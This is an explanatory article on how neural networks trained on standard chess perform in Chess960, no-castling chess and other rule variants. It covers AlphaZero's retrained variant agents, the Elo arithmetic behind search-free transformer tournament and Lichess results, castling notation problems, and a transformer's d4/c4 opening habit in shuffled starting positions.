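# Standard-chess networks in Chess960, no-castling chess and other rule variants

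## Chess networks, rule changes and learned habits

A chess network is a neural network that takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move, an estimate of the result, or both. The best known is the one in AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017 and that learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that uses the same approach. Other networks learn to imitate an existing engine by training on positions labeled with the engine's best move. With either method, the network develops habits, such as bringing its knights out early, clearing the squares between king and rook to castle, and often opening with the pawn in front of the queen. These habits work well in standard chess from the usual starting position, which is all the network has practiced.

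When the starting position, the rules or the goal of chess changes, a network can keep a habit that no longer has a reason. One way to find out how often this happens is to play a variant with a *standard network*, which has been trained only or almost only on ordinary games from the ordinary starting position. Another is to train a new agent under the variant's own rules. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) did this for nine rule changes. Such a *retrained agent* starts from random play and never trains on ordinary chess, so its habits can only come from the new rules. Where it makes the same move as the standard network, the old habit probably still has a reason.

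Learned agents may come to pursue a means for its own sake because the means and the end always went together in training. A chess variant separates the two under exact rules, and an agent retrained on that variant shows how an agent pursuing only the end would play.

### Policy, value and search

AlphaZero's network computes two things from a position $s$, written as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$ in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). One part of the network, the policy network, produces $\mathbf{p}$, a vector with a probability for every move. This output is called the prior, and it is the program's assessment of the moves before any calculation. Another part, the value network, produces $v$, an estimate of the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

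AlphaZero calculates by search. It simulates a line of moves, favouring at each step moves that have a high prior, a good average value and few visits so far. At the end of the line the value network scores the position, and the program uses that score to update the averages of the moves that led there. After many such passes (800 per move in training), it plays the move it has visited most. The prior largely determines which moves are searched. In its 2017 match with Stockfish, a conventional engine, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of the 100 games. But because its search is so selective, a good move with a tiny prior may get hardly any attention.

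Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the move probabilities that came out of the search, and the last term keeps the network's weights small. So the policy network learns to reach at a glance the conclusion that search reached by calculating. The calculation itself is missing from the target. If the search moved a knight because this made room for castling, and castling got the king out of trouble, the policy network receives only the knight move.

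Imitation training labels each position with a move but not the reason for it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the chess server Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position. For behavioural cloning, they discarded the scores and kept only the top move as the label. The loss on a position is $-\log P_\theta(a^{\mathrm{SF}} \mid s)$, which is small when the network gives Stockfish's move $a^{\mathrm{SF}}$ a high probability. Two networks could play the same knight move, one because it works out that castling comes next and the other because it has met many similar positions with that label. If they give the move the same probability, they get the same loss. A game without castling could reveal the difference, though ordinary games may never do so.

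A cloned network copies moves without learning the reasons for them. This does not make it bad at ordinary chess, but it becomes a problem when a rule change alters those reasons. In small test versions, the cloned network solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for a network trained to predict the value of each move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the second network having far more training examples.

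Some of the networks in the later cases play search-free, which means that they choose a move from the network's output without looking ahead. How much strength this costs is easiest to express in Elo ratings. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is, in the form given by Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*,

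$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5}) \approx 0.76$ per game. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, AlphaZero's policy network alone was rated 1777, its value network alone 1992, and the full program with 400 search passes per move 2470. By the same formula, the full program should score about 98% against the policy network alone. Much of AlphaZero's ability is therefore not in the policy network's prior, and a habit that appears in the prior may not appear in the moves the full program plays.

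Ratings only compare players within one pool. The largest network from the same study, a transformer (the design behind language models), reached 2895 on Lichess against people and 2299 against other programs. Possible explanations given in the study include that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that people and programs rarely play each other, so their rating scales may have diverged.

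### Castling and Chess960

Castling is the only chess move that shifts two pieces of the same side. Squares are named by a letter for the file, a to h, and a number for the rank, so White's king starts on e1 and its rooks start in the corners at a1 and h1. Under the laws of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king has just crossed. White's king and rook end up on g1 and f1 after castling towards h1, and on c1 and d1 after castling towards a1. The squares between the two pieces must be empty, and the king may not castle out of, through or into an attack. A player can no longer castle once the king has moved, and cannot castle with a rook that has moved.

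GaborHorvath's *Principles explained #2* gives two reasons for castling, making the king safer and developing a rook, and adds that people commonly forget the second. Strong players take both into account. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the AlphaZero variants study, recalls an opening in which Black gives up castling early. He thought Black's only real problems were the lost castling rights and the difficulty of connecting the rooks, which means clearing the back rank so that they protect each other.

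Castling takes one turn, but preparing for it takes at least three. To castle towards h1, White has to move the knight off g1 and the bishop off f1, and the bishop cannot leave until the pawn on e2 or g2 has moved. Meanwhile, the king and the rook must stay where they are. A player who is barred from castling can still move the king to safety one square at a time, which Lichess' *The Best Move In Chess* calls castling "by hand". Getting from e1 to g1 this way takes two moves instead of one and leaves the rook shut in on h1 behind the king, so bringing the rook into play takes more moves.

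Chess960 keeps castling but randomises the starting position. Bobby Fischer announced it in 1996, and it is also called Fischer Random and, more recently, Freestyle chess. Under FIDE's *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules*, White's back-rank pieces are placed at random, except that the bishops must stand on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. Black's pieces mirror White's. Each bishop has 4 possible squares, the queen then has 6, and the knights can be arranged in 10 ways on the five squares left. The rook, king and rook fill the last three squares in that order, which gives 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions. Number 518 in the usual list is the standard chess position, which FIDE (2026) excluded from the draw at that year's Freestyle world championship. In double Fischer Random chess (DFRC), each side's pieces are shuffled separately, so the two sides need not mirror each other.

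After castling in Chess960, the king and rook stand where they would in ordinary chess, on g1 and f1 or on c1 and d1, wherever they began. A king that starts on b1 may travel five squares to g1, while one already on g1 stays put and the rook jumps over it from h1 to f1. In some starting positions, a player can castle on the first move without having to clear any pieces out of the way.

### Four kinds of change

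Whether a standard network can play a variant at all depends on how it encodes positions and moves. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 grids the size of the board. Most of them mark where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the previous seven, and a few record other information, such as who may still castle on which side. The transformers receive a line of text called a FEN string, which gives the current board, the castling rights and some counters. Each of AlphaZero's 4,672 possible outputs combines a starting square with a direction and distance, while the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues chooses among 1,968 written moves such as e2e4. Apart from special entries for promotion, neither format specifies which piece moves.

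AlphaZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, let their network pick illegal moves. They did this to measure whether it follows the rules in strange positions separately from whether it adapts its strategy to them, since a network can do the first well and the second badly.

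A standard network can run from a new starting position, as in Chess960, and the pieces are the same as in its training. However, some combinations never occur in ordinary chess, such as a king on b1 that still has the right to castle. The castling entry also becomes ambiguous because it normally gives only the side, which is enough to identify the rook's square only in ordinary chess. The output can be ambiguous too. A king on f1 ends up on g1 whether it castles or steps sideways, so a format that records only the king's two squares has one entry for both moves and needs an extra convention to distinguish them. Tomašev and colleagues left rearranged pieces out of their study, so their retrained agents can't serve as a benchmark for this kind of change.

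Removing a move is the easiest rule change to make. The experimenter deletes the banned move from the network's output, and the network chooses among the rest. Banning castling also requires a choice about the input, which includes castling rights. If the rights are turned off from the start, the network receives an opening position that can occur in ordinary chess only after the rooks have moved out and back. If the rights stay on, every input looks normal, but the value network's evaluations may depend on castling, which will never be legal. The two setups could give different results. Limiting pawns to one square at a time involves no such choice, because no input describes how pawns move.

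Some variants add moves, such as sideways pawn steps and captures of a player's own pieces. The starting position looks normal, and positions that the old rules could not produce appear only later in the game. Many of the new moves already have an entry in the network's output, because the output format mostly ignores which piece is moving. A pawn moving from e4 to d4, for example, uses the same entry as a rook making that move. One exception is a pawn that promotes by a double step from the sixth rank, which is legal in one of the AlphaZero variants but absent from the list of 1,968 moves. Since the training games contained no sideways pawn moves, the network's prior for such a move carries no information about how good it is. Without search, the network still plays as if the standard rules applied. A search that uses the new rules can find the new moves if it gives them enough visits.

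A rule change can alter the goal of the game without changing the network's input. In one AlphaZero variant, stalemate, where the side to move has no legal move but is not in check, counts as a win instead of a draw. The network learned the goal from its training results and labels, and no input specifies it, so editing the input can't change the goal. Search partly corrects for this because it can score finished games by the new rule, but it still evaluates unfinished lines with a value network trained on the old one. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. This changes both the goal and the starting position, so a bad result could come from either.

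### Three results that look alike

If a standard network plays no-castling chess with castling deleted from its output, the rule alone explains why it never castles. A learned habit of preparing to castle could still show in its other moves, for example if it moves the knight off g1 and the bishop off f1 while keeping the king on e1 and the rook on h1.

If a standard-chess network playing no-castling chess still has its king on e1 at move 15, this could be a *carried-over habit*. In standard chess, a king on e1 with empty squares beside it is usually about to castle, so leaving it there was fine. The network may still leave it there even though castling is no longer allowed.

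The mistake could also come from a missing pattern. Perhaps the right plan was to walk the king over by hand and free the rook by some other route, and the network has seen too few examples to give that plan a decent probability. It would then be lacking knowledge rather than applying an old habit. Chess960 has a clearer example: a bishop can start on a1 behind its own pawn on b2, a position that no ordinary game can reach.

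The habit may also still be right for another reason. If blocked pawns fill the centre, the king may be safe on e1. The knight and bishop moves are even more likely to remain good, because both pieces are more useful off the back rank whether or not anyone castles.

A retrained agent is most useful for checking whether a move that looks like a habit from standard chess has a reason under the new rules. It does if the agent's prior favours the same move in the same position. The comparison should allow for different plans, because AlphaZero retrained without castling moves its king to safety by many routes and at different times, so there is no single correct plan to compare against.

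Telling a carried-over habit from a missing pattern is harder. Move probabilities add up to one, so too much on an old move means too little on others. One check is to delete the habitual move as well and see where its probability goes. If it goes to the retrained agent's choice, the network had the pattern, but the habit outweighed it. If it spreads over pointless moves, the pattern is probably missing. For castling, a second check is to switch the castling rights in the input on and off. If a preparatory move loses probability when the rights are off, it was connected to castling in some way inside the network. If it keeps its probability, it is either a blind habit or good for other reasons, and a comparison with the retrained agent is needed to tell which.

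When a standard network and a retrained agent choose different moves in a single position, the retrained agent's move could be the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues had no outside opponents to test each retrained agent against. They assumed that the agents were about equally strong because most of the rule changes are small, and relied on Kramnik's assessment of the games as a further check.

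## Search-free transformers playing Chess960

Two research groups had transformers trained on standard chess play Chess960 without search. Both measured playing strength, which shows how much worse the models play in Chess960 but not why. Ruoss and colleagues compared two online ratings. Mészáros and colleagues also tested theirs against the same opponents in both kinds of chess, which makes their result much easier to interpret.

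### A small transformer on Lichess

For their Chess960 test, Ruoss and colleagues used the smallest of their three main transformers, with 9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It learned to predict how good each legal move is, a target called the action-value. To produce the training labels, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. A standard formula then converted its score $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

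$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn ($c = 100$) comes to about 59%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins. The network receives a position $s$ and a candidate move $a$, and returns a probability for each bin $z_i$. The training label is a narrow bell curve centred on Stockfish's value, so a prediction one bin off costs less than one forty bins off. If $q_i$ is the part of the curve that falls in bin $i$, the loss is

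$$-\sum_i q_i \log P_\theta(z_i \mid s, a).$$

In a game, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest expected win percentage.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained one network to predict the value of a position and another to predict Stockfish's best move (behavioural cloning). A program using the position-value network evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. With 40 million training examples each, the position-value and action-value networks finished within 12 Elo points of each other in a tournament, and the cloned network finished about 250 points behind them. According to the study, the cloned network probably did worse because a best-move label holds less information than a score. An action-value network also learns how bad the rejected moves are, which could help when a shuffled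 position makes the usual best move a poor one.

The 9M transformer reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2054, playing almost entirely against other programs in games of a few minutes per player. In Chess960 it reached 1539, also against programs. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that Chess960 positions were too far from the training data for their models to handle.

If both ratings came from one pool, a gap of 515 points would mean that the Chess960 version scores about 5% against the standard version. But Lichess rates the two kinds of chess separately, and each rating depends on who accepted a game. The largest transformer in the same study, for example, had a blitz rating 596 points higher against people than against programs. The 9M transformer played programs for both ratings, but the programs that play Chess960 may be a different group from those that play blitz, which could explain some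 of the gap. The study gives no margin of error or number of games for the Chess960 rating. The 9M transformer is probably weaker at Chess960 than at standard chess, but how much weaker is uncertain.

### A larger transformer that copies moves

In the October 2025 version of the study, Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer with the same design as the largest one from 2024, but by behavioural cloning. Training made almost five passes through about 525 million positions from the 2024 dataset. They had first removed about 2.5 million positions that only a pawn promotion can produce, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour, so that they could use these to test the network on material it had never seen.

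This network chooses the most probable of its 1,968 outputs, whether or not the move is legal. In the tournament games, 99.92% of its moves were legal in standard chess (about one illegal move in 1,250) and 99.36% in Chess960 (about one in 156). Some of the illegal moves in standard games may have come after promotions, because 0.29% of the positions it faced in those games were of the kind removed from its training data.

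The network was less reliable on the first move of a game. From the 959 non-standard Chess960 starting positions, 96.45% of its first moves were legal and about 34 were illegal. On 1,000 puzzles containing the excluded piece combinations, it made only four illegal moves. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, one that was shielding its own king from attack. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal.

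So the network has learned how the pieces move well enough to apply it to boards unlike any in its training. But following the rules doesn't show that it plays well. A program that picks legal moves at random never breaks a rule either, and *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses such a program as the lower bound for measuring the chess strength of language models.

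### The same opponents in both kinds of chess

Mészáros and colleagues measured the transformer's strength in two tournaments, one in standard chess and one in Chess960. Its opponents in both were five weakened versions of Stockfish, at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Lower levels add more noise to Stockfish's search. Every pair of players played 100 games in each tournament, so each player had 500 per tournament, half of them as White.

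| Player | Score, standard | Relative Elo, standard | Score, Chess960 | Relative Elo, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 75% | +205 | 79% | +240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 64% | +114 | 71% | +169 |
| Transformer | 61% | +88 | 36% | −110 |
| Stockfish level 2 | 46% | −27 | 52% | +14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | 34% | −126 | 39% | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | 19% | −253 | 23% | −227 |

The transformer finished third in standard chess, close behind level 3, and fifth in Chess960, just behind level 1. Its score fell by 25 percentage points, whereas chance typically shifts a score by about two points over 500 games.

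The relative Elo figures understate the transformer's fall. They average zero within each tournament, so when the transformer gets worse, every other player's figure goes up. The average of the five Stockfish levels is a better baseline. The transformer fell about 237 points relative to that average, from 105 above it in standard chess to 132 below it in Chess960.

This comparison works only if the Stockfish levels are as strong in Chess960 as in standard chess. The gaps between them barely changed. Level 4 was 458 points above level 0 in standard chess and 467 points above it in Chess960. But all five levels could have become weaker by a similar amount, which a tournament among them wouldn't show. If they did, the transformer lost more than 237 points.

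Unbalanced starting positions are not a good explanation either. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish to evaluate all 960 starting positions and found an average advantage for White of 0.33 pawns, with a spread of 0.12. In the standard position, the advantage was 0.28. Since each player had White in half of its games, any remaining imbalance should mostly cancel out.

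### What could cause the loss after the opening

The standard games began with lines from the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, a reference work that classifies openings. In the Chess960 games, Stockfish at full strength made the first ten moves for both sides before the weaker players took over. The transformer therefore did not play the opening in either set of games, and its marked preference for a few pawn moves at the very start of a Chess960 game did not influence these results.

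Chess960 positions can still look unlike standard chess well after move ten. A bishop may still be in the corner where it began, or a rook may be stuck on a file where rooks seldom stand so early. A tournament score doesn't show whether a network lacks patterns for these positions or is applying habits from standard chess.

The tests on excluded positions suggest that the transformer's tactics hold up better than its other moves. On puzzles, where only one move is good, it chose Stockfish's move 70.5% of the time for ordinary puzzles and 67.7% for those with excluded piece combinations. It found the complete solution in 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the others. On positions taken from games, which usually allow several reasonable moves, it agreed with Stockfish 56.3% of the time for ordinary boards but only about 30% for boards with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops.

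Some of that drop may be harmless, because a player with three queens often has many ways to win, and matching Stockfish's choice is then partly luck. Still, if Chess960 positions behave similarly, the transformer is probably losing more through its quiet moves than through missed tactics. Running Stockfish over the tournament games would settle this with fairly little compute, by measuring how much each of the transformer's moves gave away.

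Illegal moves could account for a surprising share of the loss. The paper does not state what happened in the tournament when the transformer made one. Suppose that it forfeited the game, that it had to make 40 moves per game, and that mistakes were independent of each other. The chance of at least one illegal move is then

$$1 - 0.9936^{40} \approx 23\%$$

in Chess960, and about 3% in standard chess. If the transformer would otherwise have scored half a point on average in the games it forfeited, the extra forfeits alone would cost it about 10 of the 25 percentage points. Shorter games would reduce this figure. If the tournament program replaced illegal moves with legal ones, the cost would be much smaller.

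The two sets of games also began differently. The standard games started with lines from an opening encyclopaedia, which resemble what people play on Lichess, the source of the training positions. In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves, which leads to positions that people may rarely reach, even from the standard starting position. Part of the 237 points may come from the engine's choice of opening rather than from the shuffled pieces. A set of standard games in which Stockfish also played the first ten moves would separate the two effects. I expect this to be the easiest of the experiment's gaps to close.

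### How to tell a network that it may castle

Castling is a possible technical cause. The usual notation gives only the king's start and end squares, such as e1g1 or e1c1 for White, which can be ambiguous in Chess960. python-chess, a widely used library that Mészáros and colleagues cite, avoids this by writing Chess960 castling as a king move onto the rook's square, so castling with a king on e1 and a rook on h1 is written e1h1.

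A transformer trained on standard games already has an output for e1h1. void4 (2021) published a short script that lists every move a queen or knight can make on an empty board, and such a list includes e1h1 because a queen can move along the first rank. But in the training data, only a rook or a queen ever made this move. It was never legal with a king on e1 and a friendly rook on h1, so a cloned network should give it almost no probability in that position. An action-value network would return some win percentage for it, but nothing in training connected that number to castling.

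The castling rights in the input, normally the letters KQkq, also need a convention. Chess Programming Wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation* describes two extensions for Chess960. X-FEN keeps these letters, while Shredder-FEN replaces them with the letters of the rooks' files. Both fit into the four characters that Ruoss and colleagues reserve for castling in their transformers' input, but file letters never appear there when a network is trained on standard games.

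A program can translate between the notations before and after it runs the network. But the network has only learned castling moves that start from e1 or e8, so translation can't provide a castling move for a king on b1, for example. White's king starts on e1 in 204 of the 960 starting positions, and the king and both rooks start on their usual squares in only 18.

Neither study states which notation it used for Chess960. The README in the 9M transformer's code release, Google DeepMind's *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), does not mention the variant. If a program passed castling moves to the network in an unfamiliar form, some of the apparent loss in chess understanding would be due to formatting.

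This problem should matter less in the tournament of Mészáros and colleagues, where Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side and could castle during them. Castling attempts that failed because of the notation would also count as illegal moves, which made up only 0.64% of moves in total. A network that never tried to castle would not add to that figure. On Lichess, both transformers had to play the opening themselves, so the problem could have hurt their results more. Counting how often they castled in those games would be a simple check.

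### Why one Lichess rating did not fall

Mészáros and colleagues also ran their transformer on Lichess, where it seemed to play Chess960 as well as standard chess. Its rating was 1550 in standard bullet chess, which gives each player only a minute or two, and 1571 in Chess960, with each rating based on 100 games.

| | Standard bullet | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 |
| Players rated below the transformer | 48.5% | 42.9% |
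| Average rating of its opponents | 1572 | 2041 |
| Games against people | 14% | 57% |
| Wins / draws / losses | 24% / 41% / 35% | 23% / 14% / 63% |

The difference of 21 points is well within the margins of error, and the two ratings are on different scales. In Chess960 the transformer had the higher rating but was ahead of fewer players. Ratings aren't directly comparable even between blitz and bullet, which are both standard chess. The transformer's blitz rating of 1493, from 55 games, was lower than its bullet rating but put it ahead of a larger share of players, 51%.

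The strength of the opposition is harder to interpret. Counting draws as half, the transformer scored 44.5% in bullet against opponents averaging 1572, about what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 1550. In Chess960 it scored 30% against opponents averaging 2041. The formula predicts only 6% for a player rated 1571 who always faces opponents of that strength. (Lichess uses a refinement of Elo called Glicko-2, but it would not change the picture much.)

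A wide spread in opponents' ratings could reconcile the figures. If half were rated 1500 and half 2580, their average would be 2040, and a player rated 1571 would score about 60% against the weaker half and almost nothing against the stronger half, or 30% overall. Losses to the stronger half would barely lower the player's rating, so it would depend almost entirely on the other games. The actual distribution could be different, or the rating may not have fully adjusted to the results after 100 games. In either case, a Chess960 rating as high as the bullet rating is weak evidence that the transformer plays Chess960 equally well.

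Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people lose strength in Chess960 too. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, whereas people depend on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If the transformer and its human opponents get worse by a similar amount, its rating against them stays the same. This would also help explain why the 9M transformer's rating fell so far, since almost all its opponents were programs.

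I find the explanation plausible, but the Lichess results do not test it. The transformer played only about 14 of its 100 bullet games against people, so its standard rating mostly reflects its results against programs. In Chess960, most of its opponents were human. The largest transformer of 2024 was rated much higher against people than against programs within the same variant. A shift towards human opponents could have raised this transformer's Chess960 rating in the same way, even if people are no worse at Chess960.

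Memorised openings also don't fit the tournament result well. The transformer's loss came after move ten, while a person who has lost their opening knowledge is worse off before then. The two losses could happen to be similar in size, but nobody has measured them on a common scale. The transformer also doesn't memorise openings quite as people do. Its training set contains each position only once, however many games reached it, so it was trained on even the most popular opening positions only about five times. It is probably familiar with many similar positions instead.

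Repetition makes the bullet rating even less reliable. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the transformer receives only the current board as input, with no record of earlier positions, so it can repeat a position by accident. Ruoss and colleagues had built a partial safeguard against this into their program. Mészáros and colleagues give repetition as one reason for their transformer's many draws on Lichess. If it was winning in many of the 41% of bullet games it drew, its standard rating is too low, which could hide some loss of strength in Chess960.

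A direct test of the human explanation would have the transformer play the same people and the same programs in both standard chess and Chess960, all at the same speed. If the explanation is right, the transformer's score in Chess960 should fall against the programs but stay roughly level against the people. Splitting the existing games by type of opponent would be a start, though 14 bullet games against people are too few to learn much from.

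### Follow-ups in 2026

The study by Mészáros and colleagues appeared in two further versions in 2026, as *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* at the machine-learning conference ICLR and as *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* at ICML. The 2025 abstract led with the network's ability to generalise. The new abstracts describe its grasp of the rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited", which fits the tournament results better. They still note that the gap is smaller against people on Lichess.

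*Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) presents a transformer that treats each square of the board as a separate unit of input, so researchers can trace activity inside the network to particular squares. They could use such a network to look for traces of castling in shuffled positions, for example by testing whether the squares around g1 still influence a move when the king is on b1 and the rook is on a1.

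Language models show a similar weakness when the rules change but the position does not. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti tested two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on atomic chess, in which a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. They chose positions where a familiar pattern is a trap and compared the models' moves under atomic and standard rules. On average, the moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under atomic rules. More reasoning reduced that loss, but it remained larger than under standard rules. Because the positions were identical under both sets of rules, unfamiliar piece placement can't explain the difference, whereas it could in Chess960.

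## The first moves a transformer chooses from shuffled starting positions

The Chess960 tournament games began at move eleven, so they don't show how the transformer opens a game. To test this, Mészáros and colleagues gave the network the 959 non-standard starting positions and counted the first moves it chose for White. They did the same with Stockfish 17, searching 20 plies deep. In the table, d4 means that the pawn on d2 moves two squares, whatever piece stands behind it.

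| First move | Transformer | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| d4 | 360 | 150 |
| c4 | 335 | 117 |
| e4 | 70 | 148 |
| f4 | 44 | 124 |
| a4, b4, g4 or h4 | 20 | 309 |
| Any pawn, one square | 22 | 85 |
| Any knight move | 74 | 26 |
| Illegal move | 34 | 0 |

The transformer played d4 or c4 in 695 positions (72%), while Stockfish did so in 267 (28%). The transformer moved one of the four outer pawns two squares in 2% of positions, and Stockfish did so in 32%. The study lists only legal moves, which total 925 for the transformer. Its other 34 moves were illegal.

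The total variation distance measures how far apart two such distributions are. If $p_m$ and $q_m$ are the shares of move $m$ for the two players, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_m |p_m - q_m| = \frac{510}{959} \approx 0.53.$$

The transformer would have to change at least 510 of its 959 moves to match Stockfish's totals. Even then, it might choose different moves from Stockfish in individual positions.

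### The same position in a mirror

Every Chess960 starting position has a twin in which the pieces stand in reverse order. Santiago Beltrán uses this symmetry in a chapter of Nickel's *Chess 960 yearbook 2025* to halve the number of positions worth studying. A good d4 in one position corresponds to e4 in its twin, and c4 to f4. Only castling breaks the symmetry, because the king ends up on g1 or c1, which are not mirror images.

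A player who chooses moves based only on where the pieces are should therefore play d4 about as often as e4, and c4 about as often as f4. Stockfish does, playing d4 150 times and e4 148 times, and c4 117 times and f4 124 times. Castling may change its choice in individual positions, but the effects nearly cancel out. The transformer played d4 360 times and e4 only 70 times, and c4 335 times and f4 only 44 times. In at least 580 of the 695 positions where it played d4 or c4, it did not play the mirrored move in the position's twin.

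This is strong evidence of a carried-over habit, because in standard chess there are reasons to treat the two sides of the board differently. The queen on d1 protects a pawn that moves to d4, while a pawn on e4 starts out unprotected. Moving the f-pawn opens a diagonal to the king on e1, and moving the c-pawn opens one for the queen. In the twin of the standard position, the king and queen have swapped places, so these reasons apply to the opposite sides of the board.

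In the yearbook, Stockfish 16 rates e4 highest in the standard position, at +0.21 pawns, followed by d4 at +0.19, knight to f3 at +0.15 and c4 at +0.10, so the transformer is not simply repeating the best first move of standard chess. The transformer's preference probably comes from the many early positions in its training set in which the c- and d-pawns have not moved.

### How much the choice depends on the position

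A program that always played d4 would match Stockfish's move in 150 of the 959 positions (15.6%). The transformer matched it in 218 (22.7%), so it does more than play d4 every time, but it gains only 68 positions over that baseline.

Another baseline keeps the number of times the transformer chose each move but assigns those moves to positions at random. Multiplying the two players' shares for each move and adding the results gives an expected agreement of about 12%, or 117 positions. The maximum possible agreement with the same totals is 959 − 510 = 449 positions. The transformer's 218 matches are therefore about 30% of the way from the random baseline to the maximum.

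An exact match is a strict test when several first moves are good, so Mészáros and colleagues also checked whether the transformer's move was among Stockfish's top 3, 5 or 10. They estimated that a starting position has about 12 realistic moves (eight double pawn steps and four knight moves), so a random choice among them would be in the top three about 25% of the time.

| Stockfish's list | Transformer's move is on it | Random choice among 12 |
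|---|---|---|
| Best move | 22.7% | 8.3% |
| Top 3 | 52.2% | 25.0% |
| Top 5 | 66.4% | 41.7% |
| Top 10 | 88.8% | 83.3% |

The top-10 figure is not very informative, because almost any sensible move is on the list. The top-3 figure of 52% is twice the chance level, but random choice is too easy a baseline. Always playing d4 would match the single best move 15.6% of the time, against 8.3% for random choice, because d4 is often good. It would probably also be among the top three moves more than 25% of the time, but the study does not give that figure, so it is unclear how much of the 52% comes from using the position.

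The count of 12 is also approximate because it leaves out single pawn steps, which Stockfish chose 85 times. It also leaves out castling on the first move, though Stockfish never chose that.

Mészáros and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 starting positions that did not have to follow the Chess960 rules, so both bishops could be on the same colour or the king could be outside the rooks. The transformer chose Stockfish's best move 22.8% of the time and one of its top three 49.9% of the time, almost the same as on Chess960 positions.

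### When d4 loses its point

In standard chess, d4 opens a diagonal for the bishop on c1. In Chess960, White's dark-squared bishop starts on a1, c1, e1 or g1 with equal probability. Moving the d-pawn also opens a diagonal from e1, but a pawn on d4 blocks the bishop's long diagonal from a1 or g1, so d4 obstructs this bishop in half of the starting positions.

Start 959 is an example of the second kind. From a1 to h1, White has rook, king, rook, knight, knight, queen, bishop, bishop. A pawn on d4 would be unprotected and would block the diagonal that the g1 bishop can use once the f-pawn has moved. Playing c4 opens a diagonal towards the king on b1. Stockfish 16's four best moves in the yearbook are a4 (+0.19), g4 and f4 (both +0.16) and g3 (+0.15). Either g-pawn move opens the h1 bishop's diagonal, and f4 opens the g1 bishop's. After a4, the a1 rook can come out through a3, as it does in one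 of the yearbook's lines.

In start 6, by contrast, the bishops are on their usual squares, c1 and f1, although the queen is on a1. The best move is clearly d4 at +0.35, with the next two at +0.13. A learned preference for d4 would therefore produce the best move, for the same reason that d4 is good in standard chess.

The transformer also seems to be missing a pattern when a bishop starts in the corner. A bishop on a1 has only one diagonal, and the pawn on b2 blocks it. *Chess960 Superhumans!*, a column on computer chess games, treats b3 or b4 as the natural way to bring this bishop into play. For a bishop on h1, the corresponding moves are g3 and g4. White has a bishop on a1 or h1 in 420 of the 960 starting positions. Across all 959 positions in the test, Stockfish moved the b- or g-pawn 208 times and the transformer only 10 times.

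In standard chess, b3 and g3 are common, but they make room for a bishop to move to b2 or g2, never for one already in the corner. The totals don't show whether the transformer fails to recognise these moves or just favours d4 more strongly.

People avoid these pawn moves too. In start 911, Stockfish's first choice is a4, but Beltrán reports in *Non human 960 openings IV* that only 120 of 25,397 human games on Lichess began that way. He also describes a round of the 2025 Freestyle finals in which the engine rated a4 among the best moves, but every player chose e4. When both bishops start in the same corner, on a1 and b1, people usually play c4 and b3. In *Patterns in 960 starting positions I*, Beltrán finds that the engine often suggests h4 instead, or g4 if the queen is on h1.

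Because the transformer's training positions came from human games, perhaps few of them had an early g4 or h4 as the right move.

### What the habit costs

The totals do not show how much worse d4 or c4 is than Stockfish's move. If d4 is only 0.02 pawns worse, the transformer is just choosing between nearly equal moves. The yearbook lists only four moves per position, so when d4 is missing, as in start 959, how much worse it is remains unknown.

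In start 6, playing the second-best move instead of d4 gives up 0.22 pawns. This lowers White's winning chances by about 2 percentage points, according to the formula used to convert Stockfish's scores for the 2024 transformers. In start 80, Stockfish 17 recommends g4, which people play in 2% of games. They most often play b3, in 37% of games, and a good reply to it cuts White's advantage to about 0.20 pawns. An older Stockfish had rated the starting position above 0.50.

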